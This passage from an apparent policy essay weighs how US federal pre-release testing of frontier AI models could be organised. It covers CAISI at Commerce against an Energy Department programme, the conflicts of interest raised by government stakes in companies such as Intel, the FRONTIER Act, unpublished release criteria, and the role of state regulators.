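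The argument for Commerce is that CAISI already tests models there, while a new agency would have to recruit scarce experts from scratch. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls CAISI an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release. The main alternative is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would make developers submit their models to a programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would separate the regulator from the Intel stake, but the Energy Department also owns shares, including 5% of the mining company Lithium Americas, and it promotes nuclear power.

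Moving shareholdings is easier than moving a regulator. Congress could transfer the Intel stake, and any AI shares the government acquires, to a fund run independently of both departments. This would remove the conflict inside Commerce but not in the White House, because the Secretary answers to a president who has boasted of the gain on Intel. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left the regulator especially exposed. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the under secretary who ran the system, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A fixed term, with removal only for stated causes, would give that official some protection, but less if courts let presidents ignore such clauses.

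The rules in force now are harder to check than any of the bills. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April 2026 already amount to licensing AI models, even though Trump's June order said it created no licensing requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that by mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for releases. As long as the criteria are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether companies that offer the government shares get easier treatment. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would do more to expose a trade of shares for easier treatment than an unenforceable ban would.

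State governments offer a further safeguard, because they can regulate developers without owning any of them. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Jacobs describes the SAFE draft as "a floor – not a ceiling". A state regulator could therefore act against a developer even if the federal government held shares in it and preferred to wait. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would still have some financial interest, because its budget depends heavily on income tax from people who make money on technology shares.
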